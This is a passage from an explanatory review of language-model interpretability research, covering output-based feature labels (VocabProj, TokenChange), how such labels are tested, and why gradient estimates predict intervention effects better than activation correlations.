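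These neurons had been chosen for their effect on the same question used to test them, and the groups had much weaker effects on other questions. Values from unrelated two-step questions also removed most of the preference for the right answer, so part of the effect is disruption rather than the transfer of "France". In more than half the cases where the answer changed, two groups with no neuron in common could each change it. So finding a neuron that can change an answer doesn't show that it is the only one that can.

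Ahmad and colleagues give a broader example. In Llama-3-8B, replacing one neuron's value with its value from the opposite statement removed 52.7% of the model's preference for the right true-or-false verdict. In three other models, a pair of neurons accounted for 54 to 57% of this preference. Even after these changes, the models still preferred the right answer on average. Neither study tested whether someone could have found these neurons from GPT-4's labels, so the two studies weaken Huang and colleagues' doubts about single neurons more than their criticism of the labels.

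### Labels based on outputs

If a label is meant to help someone control a network, it makes sense to base it on the unit's effects. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways of doing this for language models.

**VocabProj** uses only the weights. It takes the vector *v* that represents the unit in the layer's activation space and converts it into one score per token in the model's vocabulary:

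w = W · LayerNorm(*v*),

where W is the matrix that the model uses to produce its output and LayerNorm is its final rescaling step. The highest scores belong to the tokens the unit promotes most and the lowest to those it suppresses most. GPT-4o mini then writes a label from these tokens.

**TokenChange** intervenes by holding the unit at a high activation on 32 random passages. It records which tokens' scores change most and again has GPT-4o mini write a label.

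Gur-Arieh and colleagues used two tests to compare these labels with ordinary ones written from top-activating examples. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that fitted the label and five neutral ones, and the label passed if the fitting sentences activated the unit more on average. In the output test, the researchers amplified the unit while the model containing it wrote text, then did the same for two random units. A language model then picked which of the three sets of text matched the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

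Labels from top examples did better on the input test, while labels from VocabProj and TokenChange did better on the output test. For neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, labels from top examples passed the input test 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange. For one group of sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2, labels from top examples passed the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for VocabProj and 54.9% for TokenChange. Combining all three sources usually gave the best results on both tests.

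Both tests are fairly lenient. Any difference in average activation is enough to pass the input test, and the output test compares the unit only with random units. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also describe the output test as fairly noisy.

They then compared labels from top examples with VocabProj labels for 100 features, considering only labels that had passed both tests:

| Relation between the two labels | Share |
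|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| They describe different aspects that fit together | 23% |
| The output-based label is more general | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

Labels that pass both tests are presumably more alike than most, so 41% may overstate how often the two kinds of label agree. One feature in the paper was active mainly on text about business and competition, and amplifying it made the model write about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither suggests alone.

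Output-based labels can also help when a feature has no top examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that had never been active on the text in a public database and used their output-based descriptions to write prompts for them. The prompts activated 62% of the features from one part of the model and 9% of those from another. Most of the activated features responded to a prompt with just one ordinary token.

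Paulo and colleagues likewise found that scoring labels by an intervention's effects accounts for features that other scores miss. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, Paulo and colleagues also found a negative correlation between several input-based scores and an intervention-based one. A high detection or fuzzing score is therefore no reason to expect a label to describe the feature's effects too.

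A unit's weights can also mislead about its effect. Ahmad and colleagues searched for neurons and other directions whose weights promote or suppress words for "true" and "false". Some had no effect on the verdict, and others pushed against the correct one. VocabProj could reasonably label such a neuron "truth", but someone who amplified it to improve the model's accuracy might reduce it instead. Output-based labels therefore need to be tested with interventions as much as input-based ones do.

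### From activations to interventions

Researchers often choose which features to amplify or delete by how closely their activations correlate with some behaviour. Guo and colleagues show why this can fail. Suppose two units always have the same activation, and the network's output is a copy of the second unit's. The first unit is then perfectly correlated with the output, but raising the first unit alone doesn't change the output.

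More data of the same kind would not help, because ordinary inputs never separate the two units. Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this result. When an intervention changes activations in a way that the inputs never do, correlations and similar statistics don't determine even the direction of its effect without further assumptions about the network. This includes the correlation between a unit and its label.

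Someone with access to the network can do better by calculating the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each activation changes. The estimated effect is

α = average of Δ(H) · ∇F(H),

where H is the list of activations, Δ(H) the change that the researcher plans to make and ∇F(H) the gradient of the output F. In the example with two units, the gradient for the first unit is zero, so α is correctly zero. The calculation takes one backward pass through the network per prompt.

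Guo and colleagues compared this gradient estimate with predictions from a linear model fitted to activations and outputs. They tested both on sparse-autoencoder features from four language models, using tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. When deleting a single feature changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97% of cases, depending on the language model, and the linear model did so in 17 to 35%. The linear model did worse than random guessing partly because it used only the last token and often predicted no change, which counted as wrong.

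In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Deleting the feature that a standard discovery method ranked first barely changed that probability, but deleting the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been making the right answer less likely. Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing the overall results, but the broader comparison is consistent with it. In every combination of model and task, groups of up to ten features chosen by gradient had larger effects on new prompts than groups chosen by correlation.

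This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' finding that correlation was a good way to choose neurons, because they replaced the activations of large groups, which could include many neurons that don't matter along with some that do. Correlation can narrow the search to a promising group without identifying which members have an effect. Guo and colleagues also consider discovery scores useful for finding candidates.

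The gradient describes only small changes accurately. It still worked well when the researchers changed a feature's activation by about its highest observed value. At five times that amount, the real effect differed from the estimate by more than half the estimate's size in most cases. Someone who plans to amplify a feature that strongly has to test the intervention at that strength.
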